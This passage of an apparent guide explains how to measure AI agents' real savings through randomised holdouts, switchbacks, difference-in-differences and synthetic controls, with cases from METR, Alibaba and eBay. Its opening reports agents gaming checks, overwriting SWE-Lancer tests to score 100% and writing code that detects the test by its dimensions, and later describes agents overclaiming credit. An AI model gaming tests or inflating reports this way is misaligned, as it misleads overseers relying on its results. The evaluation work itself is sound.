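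The agent shouldn't be able to alter the billing data or the code that measures its results. Zhu and colleagues showed that in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests with ones that always pass and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Similarly, a cloud agent with permission to edit cost labels could move a server's charges out of the category the company tracks.

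Even a record the agent can't change may be incomplete. Suppose the supplier's final April invoice comes to $415,000 because the first version left out some usage from the last week. The bill then fell by $85,000 instead of $100,000. The final invoice still has no charges for the deleted servers, so the $40,000 saved by deleting them doesn't change. But part of the $25,000 that the servers and the discount didn't explain was usage missing from the first invoice.

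Fresh inputs show whether an improvement works outside the test. For example, an agent that tunes a website on last week's traffic should be tested on next week's. Some of the new inputs should keep the original dimensions and change only the values. GPT-5.5's ReLU program recognised the test by its dimensions, so a test with different dimensions would have run the proper code and found nothing wrong. Other inputs should vary the dimensions and memory layout. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because it never varied either.

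Finally, the checker looks for costs that have moved to another account. Suppose one of the "idle" servers ran a monthly report for the finance department, which now rents a replacement from its own account for $6,000 a month. The agent's gross saving falls from $40,000 to $34,000 a month. The simple rule would have left that server alone because it was busy once a month, and would have saved $28,000 a month without the need for a replacement. The agent therefore saved $6,000 a month more than the rule would have, before counting what the agent costs to run.

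## Measuring the effect by experiment

Even with the servers gone and the invoice corrected, the company in the invented cloud example doesn't know what it would have paid without the agent. The company can measure the effect of the agent's future work by experiment. It keeps the agent out of some randomly chosen accounts, days or actions, and compares their costs with those of the rest. The part without the agent is called a holdout.

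The accounts given to the agent have to be chosen at random. Otherwise, managers might give it the most wasteful ones, where engineers were about to cut costs anyway. A coin toss doesn't depend on waste, traffic or engineers' plans, so on average the two groups are alike in all of these and in any unmeasured factors. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of the promised and measured benefits of AI agents, random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between the groups to the treatment.

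The estimated saving is the difference in means:

D = average cost without the agent − average cost with it.

Chance alone will push D above or below the true average effect, typically by about one standard error:

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀).

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of accounts or days with and without the agent, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of cost in each group. In a reasonably large experiment, the range from D − 1.96 SE to D + 1.96 SE has about a 95% chance of including the true effect.

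### Assigning accounts at random

The simplest design is to give the agent to a random half of a company's accounts, shops or sites. Comparing the two halves shows how much an average account saves by having the agent, net of any damage it does there.

This design needs a fair number of units. With four accounts, there are only six ways to choose two for the agent, so even if the agent had no effect, there would be a one in six chance that its two accounts were the cheapest. With eight accounts, there are 70 ways to choose four, and the chance that the agent's four were the cheapest would fall to one in 70.

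The design also fails when the agent's work in one account affects another. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) describes this problem in trials of heating and cooling software. Heat flows between the rooms in a trial and the rooms next door, so equipment next door can do some of the heating or cooling, and the trial then overstates the saving. The same problem arises in cloud accounts if the agent moves $6,000 of computing from an account it manages to one that is supposed to run without the agent. The first account's cost falls by $6,000 and the second's rises by $6,000, so the comparison shows a $12,000 difference even though the company has saved nothing.

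The usual remedy is to randomise units large enough to contain the spillover, such as whole buildings or departments. In August 2024, Alibaba tested a customer service agent that handled standard chats under a worker's supervision. It similarly randomised workers, giving the agent to 302 and leaving 345 without it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that chats became 3.2% shorter overall, with no significant change in customers' ratings.

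That average combines two kinds of chat, whose ratings moved in opposite directions. Chats that the agent was allowed to handle became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. The remaining chats, which people still handled from start to finish, became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. Activity logs show that workers with the agent switched away from these chats less often, which may explain the improvement. These chats made up 94% of the total, so if both kinds took about equally long, they accounted for more than half of the time saved. If Alibaba had randomised chats instead of workers, the same workers would have handled chats in both groups, and the comparison would have missed this benefit.

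A report by the agent on its own chats could have claimed far more than 3.2%. When it finished a chat alone, the chat was 64.6% shorter than similar ones handled by people without the agent. But it finished only 35% of its chats alone. A person took over the others, which lasted between 9.5% and 40.8% longer than similar chats, depending on the reason for the takeover. (Wang and colleagues got these figures by matching similar chats, so they are less secure than the randomised comparison.)

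### Switching the agent on and off

A company with one large account can instead run a switchback experiment, in which a coin toss decides whether the agent is on or off in each period. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, recommend this when there are few units or when units affect each other. For example, if a ride-hailing company tries new fares on half of its drivers, the other half will change their behaviour too, so the company treats the whole city as one unit and switches everyone's fares together.

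The question here is how costs would differ between leaving the agent on and leaving it off. Bojinov and colleagues define the effect as the average, over all periods t, of

Yₜ(1, …, 1) − Yₜ(0, …, 0).

The ones mean that the agent was on in period t and in the p periods before it, and the zeros mean that it was off in all of those periods. The number p has to be large enough that the effects of anything earlier have worn off. In ride-hailing, the effect of a temporary price rise typically fades after an hour or two.

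A switchback, which alternates days with the agent on and off, can mismeasure the saving when the agent's actions still affect costs after it is turned off. If the agent removes idle servers on its first day, every later day is cheaper whether the agent is on or off, so the switchback shows almost no saving. The error can also overstate the saving. Suppose the agent postpones $500 of data processing each day it is on, and the work runs the next day, when it is off. The first day costs $500 less and the second costs $500 more, so the experiment shows a saving of $1,000 a day that doesn't exist. Switchbacks therefore suit actions whose effects end soon after the agent is turned off, such as adjusting the number of running servers to the traffic.

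Even effects that do fade make the estimate less reliable. Without them, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of periods, so halving it takes four times as many periods. With them, the error of a plain switchback can shrink no faster than 1/∛T, according to *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022), so halving it takes at least eight times as many. The same paper finds that it helps to discard the data collected for a fixed time after each switch. Longer periods mean less data to discard but also fewer coin tosses, and *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) treats this trade-off as a central problem of the design. A company with several separate accounts can get more coin tosses by switching each one independently, an approach developed in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025).

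### Carrying out a random share of proposals

For permanent actions, the company can randomise which individual actions it carries out. The agent records each proposal before anyone decides on it. Software that the agent can't influence then gives each proposal a 50% chance of being selected, and the company carries out only the selected ones. This measures the effect of carrying out such a proposal compared with not doing so.

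Suppose the agent in the invented example proposes deleting another 200 idle servers, each costing $200 a month. The company deletes a random 100 and doesn't tell its engineers which servers are on the list. A month later, engineers and the automatic clean-up have deleted 30 of the other 100. So about 70 of the 100 servers deleted on the agent's proposal would otherwise still have been running. The gross saving is $20,000 a month, and the net saving is about $14,000, with a 95% interval of roughly $12,200 to $15,800. The net saving will fall if engineers later delete more of the remaining servers, so the company should keep tracking both groups.

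The interval is narrow because the company tracks individual servers, so swings in the total bill don't affect it. But the comparison misses any effect the agent has other than through its proposals. For instance, engineers who know an agent is watching costs might pay less attention to them, and this would affect both groups of servers equally.

Proposals can also affect each other. Two idle servers may each hold a copy of the same files, so deleting either is safe only while the other remains. The experiment also fails if engineers see the list and delete servers that the coin toss assigned to be kept, or if the agent keeps proposing the same server until the toss selects it for deletion. If a manager approves the best proposals without a coin toss, the result is correct for the remaining proposals but too low for the agent's work as a whole.

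### How long the test has to run

Suppose, in another invented case, that an agent adjusts the number of running servers every hour, and its vendor says this saves $1,200 a day. Daily cost varies with a standard deviation of $3,000. The company runs the agent on 14 random days and switches it off on 14 others. The standard error is

√(3,000²/14 + 3,000²/14) ≈ $1,134.

If the measured saving is $1,200 a day, the 95% interval runs from about −$1,020 to $3,420. The agent may be saving almost three times what the vendor says, or it may be raising costs by about $1,000 a day. The experiment is inconclusive, so it doesn't show that the agent has no effect.

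A company can work out beforehand how many days it needs. The usual formula for each arm (the days with the agent are one arm, the days without it the other) is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

σ is the standard deviation of daily cost and δ is the saving the company wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the agent does nothing, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a saving of δ if it exists. Here n is 2 × 7.84 × 9,000,000/1,440,000 = 98 days per arm, or 196 days in all. Detecting half the saving would take four times as long.

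With only 14 days per arm, the chance of detecting a real saving of $1,200 is about 18%. When a test this short does detect the saving, it overstates the amount, because the measured saving has to exceed about $2,220, nearly twice the real one, to be statistically significant.

The formula assumes that the days are independent, but an expensive Tuesday often follows an expensive Monday. If the company switches the agent once a week, seven similar days may add little more information than one, and the test has to run longer than 98 days per arm.

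The company can, however, shorten the experiment by removing some of the variation. If traffic explains three quarters of the variance in daily cost, adjusting for traffic cuts the standard deviation to $1,500 and the experiment's required length to 25 days per arm. This works only if the agent doesn't affect traffic. If the agent shuts down so many servers that the website slows and customers leave, adjusting for traffic will remove the loss as if it were chance variation and hide the damage. It is safer to adjust for forecasts or measurements made before the coin toss.

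### Developers who thought they were faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which developers who had used AI tools misjudged whether the tools had sped them up or slowed them down (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

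Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

Writing down the tasks first mattered because AI can change how much people produce for the same task. When the developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take. An evaluator who counted lines of code would have recorded this as a large gain in productivity.

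The trial also shows how chance can skew a randomised comparison. The simple difference in average times was 34%, but the AI group had ended up with slightly harder tasks by coin toss. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using forecasts the developers had made before the toss. Even the corrected figure is uncertain, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The developers also reported their own working times, though the researchers could compare these with screen recordings.

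The developers were a small group of experts working on code they knew very well, with tools from early 2025 that are now far out of date, so the result is no guide to the speed of current agents. But the gap between the measured effect and the developers' impressions is still a reason to distrust users' estimates of how much time an agent has saved them. In a later survey on AI use, METR (2026) describes surveys as a useful complement to other evidence, but a flawed one, mainly because people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

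METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to be done without AI. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

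METR (2026) estimates that AI now cuts task time by 18% for ten developers from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate is a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. The researchers believe the true gains are probably larger, because AI would have helped most with the developers and tasks missing from the data. But they consider the data very weak evidence of how much larger. A company that lets its teams opt out of the holdout will have the same problem, because the teams keenest to use AI will opt out first.

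One way round this is to give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result only compares the two models, so a company can't use it to work out how much either model helps compared with having no AI.

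### Sales that would have happened anyway

eBay used to pay search engines to show its advertisements next to search results. Many people clicked on them and then bought something, so the advertisements seemed to bring in a lot of money. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested this in a series of large field experiments at the company. The returns turned out to be a fraction of what non-experimental methods had suggested.

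Advertisements on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine is already trying to reach the site and can click the free link instead. On other searches, the advertisements won over new and occasional customers. But most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, who would have bought anyway, and the average return was negative.

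The earlier estimates were too high because people who click on an advertisement for a product are often already about to buy it. An agent that looks for savings can create the same problem by picking the most obviously idle servers, which engineers are also likely to delete first.

A sales agent resembles eBay's advertisements even more closely. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested one called Javo on 100 live websites between May and September 2026. The experiment randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, Javo or an agent running on GPT-5.2. On 20 sites, a fourth group could chat with the site's human staff. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, with an interval of 5.1% to 14.9%. The predicted range for a single new site was wider, from 2.3% to 17.7%.

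Tannenbaum counted every visitor assigned to Javo, including the 92% who never wrote to it. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis, and it prevents the agent from getting credit for attracting people who already wanted to buy. As a rough calculation, about 800 out of 10,000 visitors chatted with Javo. On the 20 sites with human staff, around 11% of those who chatted then bought, booked or became a sales lead, and 11% of 800 is about 90. Tannenbaum's planning figure for these outcomes among all visitors was 2.2%, or 220 out of 10,000, and Javo raised the total by 8%, or about 18. If these figures hold across the sites, an agent that claimed every such outcome after a chat would report about 90 when it had caused about 18.

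The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. Javo earned 16.9% more per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent but only 10.0% more than no agent, so the GPT-5.2 agent must have earned about 6% less than no agent. Either that agent discouraged customers from buying, or the figures are inconsistent. Independent reviewers might have settled which, but the study had none. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo and didn't register the study, so the result needs confirmation from someone without a stake in it.

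### What a holdout costs

Managers who object that every day without the agent wastes money are assuming that the agent saves money, which is what the experiment is meant to test. In the invented case of the agent that adjusts servers, 98 days without it would forgo $117,600 if the vendor's claim is true. If the claim is false, the company would lose nothing by switching the agent off and would save what it pays to run it.

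The company can still make the holdout cheaper by making it smaller, though the test then takes longer. These figures keep the same 80% chance of detecting a saving of $1,200 a day:

| Share of days without the agent | Length of test | Days without the agent | Savings forgone if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 196 days | 98 | $117,600 |
| 20% | 306 days | 61 | $73,200 |
| 10% | 544 days | 54 | $64,800 |

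Shrinking the holdout from 20% to 10% saves only $8,400 and adds nearly eight months to the test, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by then. A moderately small holdout is often a good compromise. Tannenbaum kept between 10% and 20% of each site's visitors away from any agent or human chat. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers experiments with seven uses of AI at an online retailer, and two of the tests gave the AI to two thirds of the customers. Reducing the variation saves more than shrinking the holdout. With the adjustment for traffic, 25 days without the agent would forgo $30,000.

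A holdout can also be temporary, so it only delays the benefit. Alibaba kept its customer service AI agent from the control group for 17 days and gave it to all workers the next day. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 3,045 of the 5,940 customer service workers waited four weeks for an AI assistant.

### Actions that can't wait for a coin toss

Some actions are too important to randomise. If an agent finds a security hole that attackers are already using, the company should close it at once. The company can write a rule beforehand that excludes such cases and randomise the rest, as long as it applies the result only to the kinds of action it randomised.

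When every account has to get the agent eventually, the company can randomise the order and compare accounts that already have it with those still waiting. This works only until the last group starts, so it will miss effects that take longer to appear.

The company can also compare the agent with an alternative, such as the simple script for deleting idle servers, rather than with no clean-up. If half of the accounts get the script and half get the agent, every account is cleaned up, and the difference in results measures what the agent adds over the script.

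Randomised experiments can't measure the effect of an event that happens only once and affects the whole company. If an agent negotiates a supplier discount, for example, the discount applies to every account from the day someone signs the deal, and there is no second company to serve as a control. Estimating the deal's effect therefore requires a non-randomised comparison.

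## Estimating the effect without an experiment

When there was no random assignment, most reports support an impact claim by comparing a figure from before the agent started with one from after. This comparison is right only if the figure would have stayed the same without the agent.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead because the outcome was often already changing before the agent started. Suppose engineers are retiring old systems, which lowers a company's monthly bill by a further $10,000 each month. Halfway through the year, the company adds an agent that does nothing. The average monthly bill is $60,000 lower in the six months after that than in the six months before, so the agent appears to have saved $60,000 a month. If the bill had been rising by $10,000 each month instead, the same comparison would have hidden a real saving of $60,000 a month.

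Seasons cause a similar error. An online shop that switches on an agent on 1 January will see its computing costs drop as the Christmas traffic ends. Comparing January with the previous January removes the seasonal effect, but the difference then includes a year of growth and price changes.

Regression to the mean is harder to spot because it needs no visible cause. An account's cost in a given month has a lasting part and a temporary part, such as a one-off data transfer. The most expensive accounts in any month tend to be those where the temporary part was unusually high, and next month it probably won't be. If overall costs are stable, the expected cost next month is roughly

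μ + ρ(x − μ),

where μ is the average across all accounts, x is the cost of the chosen accounts this month and ρ is the correlation between one month's costs and the next's. With an average of $50,000 and a correlation of 0.6, accounts that cost $90,000 this month will cost about $74,000 next month. An agent assigned to them could report a saving of $16,000 per account without doing anything.

### Patients at their worst

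The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers, in New Jersey, ran a well-known programme for people who were often in hospital. Nurses, social workers and health workers visited patients after they went home, accompanied them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits. Other cities copied the programme, although the only evidence of its effect was a before-and-after analysis of 36 patients and a study comparing 149 patients at four other sites with similar people outside the programme.

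Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (*Health Care Hotspotting*, 2020) randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme's patients were readmitted, compared with 61.7% of those who received usual care. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about 6 percentage points fewer readmissions to 7.6 more, so the programme may have had a small benefit, but not a large one.

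Among the programme's patients alone, the probability of a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. The entry rule explains this drop. Patients could join only if they had been in hospital in the previous six months, so the rate before enrolment was 100% by design, and the rate afterwards was 62%. When Finkelstein and colleagues instead compared the six months after enrolment with the period from 12 to 18 months before it, the same patients showed a 29-point rise. In both groups, admissions had climbed steeply before enrolment and fell just as steeply afterwards.

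A later analysis, *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023), found fewer readmissions among patients who took part more. That could be a real effect that doesn't show in the overall average. But nobody randomised how much each patient took part, and people with a stable home and a telephone may find it easier both to keep appointments and to stay out of hospital.

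Vendors of health software make the same mistake when they measure their own results, according to *Digital health tools and point solutions*. For example, they enrol people who have just had a heart attack and compare these patients' costs with their costs in the previous year, which included the heart attack.

The same error can arise when a manager gives an agent the most expensive accounts, or when the agent sorts the accounts by cost and starts at the top. It is especially likely with agents that respond to alerts. If an agent restarts a server whenever the website slows down, the website will nearly always get faster afterwards, because most slowdowns end by themselves.

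One precaution is to choose the accounts well before the agent starts. In the *Hotspotters Project*, a trial of care for patients with problems in several areas of life, participants first go through a control period of two to eight months so that researchers can measure how far their costs fall back without the new care. Similarly, a company could choose accounts based on their March bills and start the agent in June. The agent then can't have caused any fall in April and May.

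### Subtracting what happened elsewhere

A company that can't wait can look at what happened to similar accounts without the agent. Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group with the change in the other:

effect = (Y₁,after − Y₁,before) − (Y₀,after − Y₀,before).

Y₁ is the average outcome for the units with the agent and Y₀ the average for those without it. In the invented cloud example, suppose the company has comparable accounts that the agent never touched, and that their combined bill fell from $300,000 in March to $276,000 in April, or 8%. If the agent's account would also have fallen by 8%, its April bill would have been $460,000. The actual bill was $400,000, so the estimated effect is $60,000, not $100,000. (This treats the first April invoice as final. If late usage raised it to $415,000, the estimate would drop to $45,000.)

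The comparison removes the effect of the supplier discount even if the checker doesn't know about it. The discount was worth $35,000 on a bill of $500,000, or 7%, and it applied to every account, so it explains seven of the eight percentage points by which the other accounts fell. If the agent had negotiated the discount, however, the estimate would wrongly leave out the resulting savings, because the comparison accounts would have received the discount too.

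The $60,000 also includes the effect of anything else that happened only on this account. An engineer was cutting costs there in the same weeks, and separating the engineer's effect from the agent's requires methods other than this comparison.

The estimate also depends on whether the checker assumes that both groups' bills would have changed by the same percentage or by the same dollar amount. The other accounts' bills fell by $24,000. If the agent's account would have fallen by the same amount, its expected bill was $476,000 and the effect was $76,000. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that two groups that would have changed by the same amount generally would not have changed by the same percentage. The two groups' March and April bills can't settle which assumption is right. The percentage makes more sense here because a discount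 takes the same share of every bill and traffic affects large accounts by more dollars than small ones. The checker should choose before seeing the results, since the choice changes the estimate by $16,000 a month.

The method depends on an assumption called parallel trends. Without the agent, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average:

E[Y(0)after − Y(0)before | agent] = E[Y(0)after − Y(0)before | no agent].

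Y(0) is again the outcome without the agent, and E means the average. The groups can start at very different levels, as long as the gap between them would have stayed the same without the agent. For the cloud bill, the assumption applies to percentage changes.

The estimate also depends on the agent having no effect before it starts. If engineers hear in February that an agent is coming, they may stop shutting down idle servers and leave them for the agent. The March bill is then higher than it would have been, which makes the apparent saving larger.

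The agent's work also shouldn't affect the comparison accounts. The finance department now spends $6,000 a month replacing a server that the agent deleted. Suppose its account were in the comparison group. Without that expense, the group's bill would have fallen by 10%, to $270,000, instead of by 8%. The expected bill would then be $450,000 and the effect $50,000. The $6,000 expense would therefore have inflated the estimate by $10,000, so the company should leave finance's account out.

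Choosing comparison accounts because their March bills were similar can bias the estimated saving. Roth and colleagues describe research on groups with different average levels but the same trend, where matching on past results selects comparison units that happened to be having an extreme month. Suppose the comparison accounts normally cost much less than the agent's, but the checker picked them because they were unusually expensive in March. Their bills will then fall back in April, and the agent's saving will look too small.

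### Trying the comparison on earlier months

Nobody can observe whether the two groups would have moved together in April without the agent. But the company can check whether they did in earlier months, when no agent was working. The table pretends that the agent started in each month in turn and calculates its "saving" in the same way as for April:

| Month | Agent's account | Comparison accounts | Expected bill | Apparent saving |
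|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | $430,000 | $259,000 | | |
| November | $440,000 | $262,000 | $435,000 | −$5,000 |
| December | $450,000 | $272,000 | $456,800 | $6,800 |
| January | $440,000 | $263,000 | $435,100 | −$4,900 |
| February | $440,000 | $265,000 | $443,300 | $3,300 |
| March | $500,000 | $300,000 | $498,100 | −$1,900 |
| April (agent working) | $400,000 | $276,000 | $460,000 | $60,000 |

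The false savings are all under $7,000, so the $60,000 saving looks real. The March row also makes regression to the mean a less likely explanation. The agent's account rose from $440,000 to $500,000 that month, but the comparison accounts rose by nearly the same percentage, so whatever caused the rise affected both. If the comparison accounts had stayed at $300,000 all winter, the rise would have been specific to the agent's account, and some of the April fall could have been the end of a temporary spike.

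*Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes a formal version of this check, which ranks the final difference against the earlier ones. April's difference is the largest of the six. If the agent had no effect and each month was equally likely to have the largest difference, April would still rank first one time in six, so five earlier comparisons can't provide strong statistical evidence, however large the saving. To reduce that chance to 5%, you would need 19 earlier comparisons, which requires 20 monthly bills from before the agent started.

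Parallel trends in the past don't guarantee parallel trends afterwards. Roth and colleagues repeat an example about height. Boys and girls grow at similar rates until about 13 and then diverge, so comparing their growth before and after that age could wrongly suggest that bar mitzvahs make boys taller. Similarly, if a company switches on its agent in the same week that it moves the account to cheaper hardware, the estimate of the agent's effect could include the savings from the hardware.

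The usual statistical test of earlier trends can also miss real differences. Suppose two groups are drifting apart by the same amount before and after the agent starts, and the agent has no effect. If the test has a 50% chance of detecting the earlier drift, the main comparison has about the same chance of showing a false effect of the agent, assuming both are equally precise.

Under a stricter test, the researcher must show that any earlier difference in trends was too small to matter, rather than assume there was none. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) applied such a test to data from a published 2004 study. The results cast doubt on the study's reported effects, which could have come from differences in trends that the ordinary tests could not detect.

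### Using the account's own history

Sometimes there are no comparison accounts, because the agent works on all of them. The company can then project the earlier trend forward and see whether the bill departed from it when the agent started. Researchers call this an interrupted time series. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard model:

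Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃TXₜ.

T counts the months, and Xₜ is 0 before the agent starts and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the sudden change in level, and β₃ is the change in slope. For the idle servers, the company should expect a change in level, because their cost disappears at once. An agent that gradually rewrites inefficient software should change the slope. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the expected pattern before looking at the data.

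One paper demonstrates the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. In 59 months of hospital data, admissions for acute heart problems after the ban were 11% lower than the earlier trend predicted, and adjusting for the season hardly changed the result.

The key assumption is that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. In the Italian case, hospitals had been introducing a new test for heart damage since 2000, which could have changed how many cases they recorded. A control series, which tracks something the agent could not have affected, helps detect such changes. For example, the company could look at its bill from a different supplier. If that bill also fell in April, lower traffic is a likely cause.

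The checker can use placebo dates here too. If the method finds a large "saving" when the checker pretends the agent started in, say, January, its estimate for April isn't very reliable.

The invented cloud account has too little history for any of this. A straight line through its six bills predicts $484,000 for April, which implies a saving of $84,000. Without the unusual March bill, the line predicts $448,000 and the implied saving falls to $48,000. Both savings include the effect of the discount, which began on 1 April, four days after the agent's first deletion. The company couldn't estimate a change in slope, because it has only one bill from after the agent started. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* notes that at least two measurements before the intervention and two after it are necessary just to draw the slopes.

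Daily costs would give more information, but not in proportion to the number of days. A longer history doesn't always help, because bills from before a major redesign of the company's software may be of little use for estimating the current trend.

### Building a comparison from several units

When the agent affects one large unit, there may be no single comparison that resembles it. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several unaffected units that together behave as the affected one did before the change. The counterfactual for unit 1 at time t is

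Ŷ₁ₜ(0) = w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ,

and the estimated effect is Y₁ₜ − Ŷ₁ₜ(0). The weights can't be negative and have to add up to 1. A computer chooses them so that the average matches the affected unit as closely as possible in the earlier period.

In another invented case, a company tracks the computing cost per thousand requests. Its agent starts work on one account in April:

| | January | February | March | April |
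|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account with the agent | $5.00 | $5.20 | $5.40 | $4.70 |
| Account A | $4.00 | $4.40 | $4.80 | $5.00 |
| Account B | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $5.60 |
| Half A and half B | $5.00 | $5.20 | $5.40 | $5.30 |

The average of A and B matches the agent's account exactly until March, although neither resembles it alone. The estimated saving in April is therefore $0.60 per thousand requests. Costs per request work better here than total bills, because a weighted average of small accounts can never match a large one.

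*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) illustrates the method with German reunification in 1990. The average industrialised country was a poor comparison for West Germany because its income per person was lower even before 1990. A weighted average of Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%) closely matched West German income per person for the three decades before reunification. Readers can see these weights and question them. For example, if reunification diverted trade from Austria and hurt its economy too, the method understates the harm to West Germany.

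This method assumes that a mixture that matched the affected unit before the change would have kept matching it without the change. A long, close match makes this more believable. The three months in the table would be far too few in practice, because some mixture will often fit a short series by luck, particularly if there are many accounts to choose from. The checker can hold back the last few months before the agent started, choose the weights from the earlier months and see how well the mixture predicts those held back. The weights don't depend on anything that happens after the agent starts, so the company can calculate and record them in advance.

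The checker can also run a placebo test on each comparison account. This means pretending the account had the agent, building a synthetic control for it and measuring the gap between the two after April. Abadie divides this gap by the gap before the start date, so that accounts with a poor match don't distort the ranking. The p-value is the share of all accounts, including the one that really had the agent, whose ratio is at least as large as that account's. With eight comparison accounts, the smallest possible p-value is one in nine, or 11%.

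Synthetic controls could in principle measure the effect of an event that affects a whole company, such as a negotiated discount. The company would compare its bills with those of the supplier's other customers, which would also fall if the supplier had lowered its prices for everyone. Few companies can see each other's bills, so they may have to rely on the supplier's published prices instead. The method is also unsuitable for small effects. If a bill normally varies by 10%, a 3% saving can't be distinguished from that variation.

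### How long the saving lasts

All these methods estimate the effect for the months with data. The agent in the cloud example multiplied one month's figure by twelve. To justify that, it would have to show that the company would otherwise have kept paying for the idle servers for a year.

Suppose the company had already scheduled a clean-up for the end of May that would have deleted the same servers. The agent's deletion then saves nothing from June onwards, so it is worth $80,000 instead of $480,000. A checker who looks only at the account will not see that the saving has ended, because the servers remain deleted and their charges never return. The total saving is the sum over months of Yₜ(0) − Yₜ(1), and the counterfactual cost Yₜ(0) falls when the clean-up would have run.

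The clean-up calendar is therefore as useful as another invoice. Checkers should ask for maintenance schedules, contract end dates and engineers' task lists from before the agent started. These show what people planned to do, but not whether they would have done it on time. If the company often postpones its clean-ups by a month, the agent's deletion probably saved closer to $120,000.

Repeating the difference-in-differences calculation every month can also show when a saving ends. When the clean-up deletes idle servers in the comparison accounts in June, those accounts' bills fall, and so does the expected bill for the agent's account. This works only if the comparison accounts had a similar share of idle servers. If they had none, the clean-up wouldn't lower their bills, and the result would still include a saving from the agent after that saving had ended.

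Some savings grow over time. For example, a rule that moves old files to cheaper storage saves more each month as files accumulate. A report can cover both cases by giving the monthly effect and the months for which there is evidence, and by labelling any figures for later months as forecasts.

### Projected and measured savings in Michigan

Evaluators of energy-efficiency programmes face the same problems, and they usually start by adjusting the baseline for the weather. Suppose a programme insulates a group of buildings that used 1,000 megawatt-hours in the year before. Uses unrelated to the weather took 400 megawatt-hours, and heating took 0.2 for each of the year's 3,000 degree days (a measure of how cold it was and for how long). The next year is milder, with 2,500 degree days, and the buildings use 780 megawatt-hours. Without the insulation they would have used 400 + 0.2 × 2,500 = 900,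 so the saving is 120 megawatt-hours. A before-and-after comparison that didn't adjust for the weather would have given 220.

The 120 is a gross saving. To get the net saving, evaluators correct it for free-riders, who would have insulated their buildings anyway, and for spillover:

net = gross × (1 − free-rider share + spillover share).

With 25% free-riders and 5% spillover, the net saving is 96. The free-rider share is the hardest to estimate. Evaluators can ask customers what they would have done without the programme, but people are poor judges of that and may want to please whoever paid for the work. Comparing participants with similar customers outside the programme avoids relying on their answers, but the result depends on how similar the two groups are.

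Many programmes don't measure savings. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) cites a survey in which regulators in 81% of the US states with substantial efficiency programmes relied on engineering projections. The paper tests such projections on the Weatherization Assistance Program, which gives low-income households free insulation, furnaces and draught-proofing. The programme pays only for improvements whose projected savings exceed their cost.

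The study covered about 30,000 households in Michigan. The researchers couldn't randomly deny people a public benefit, so they randomly chose about a quarter of the households and encouraged them to apply through almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls. About 6% of the encouraged households had their homes weatherised, compared with about 1% of the others. The researchers then divided the difference in energy use between the two groups by the difference in participation, about five percentage points. For example, if the encouraged group as a whole used 1% less energy, the homes that joined because of the encouragement must have saved about 20%.

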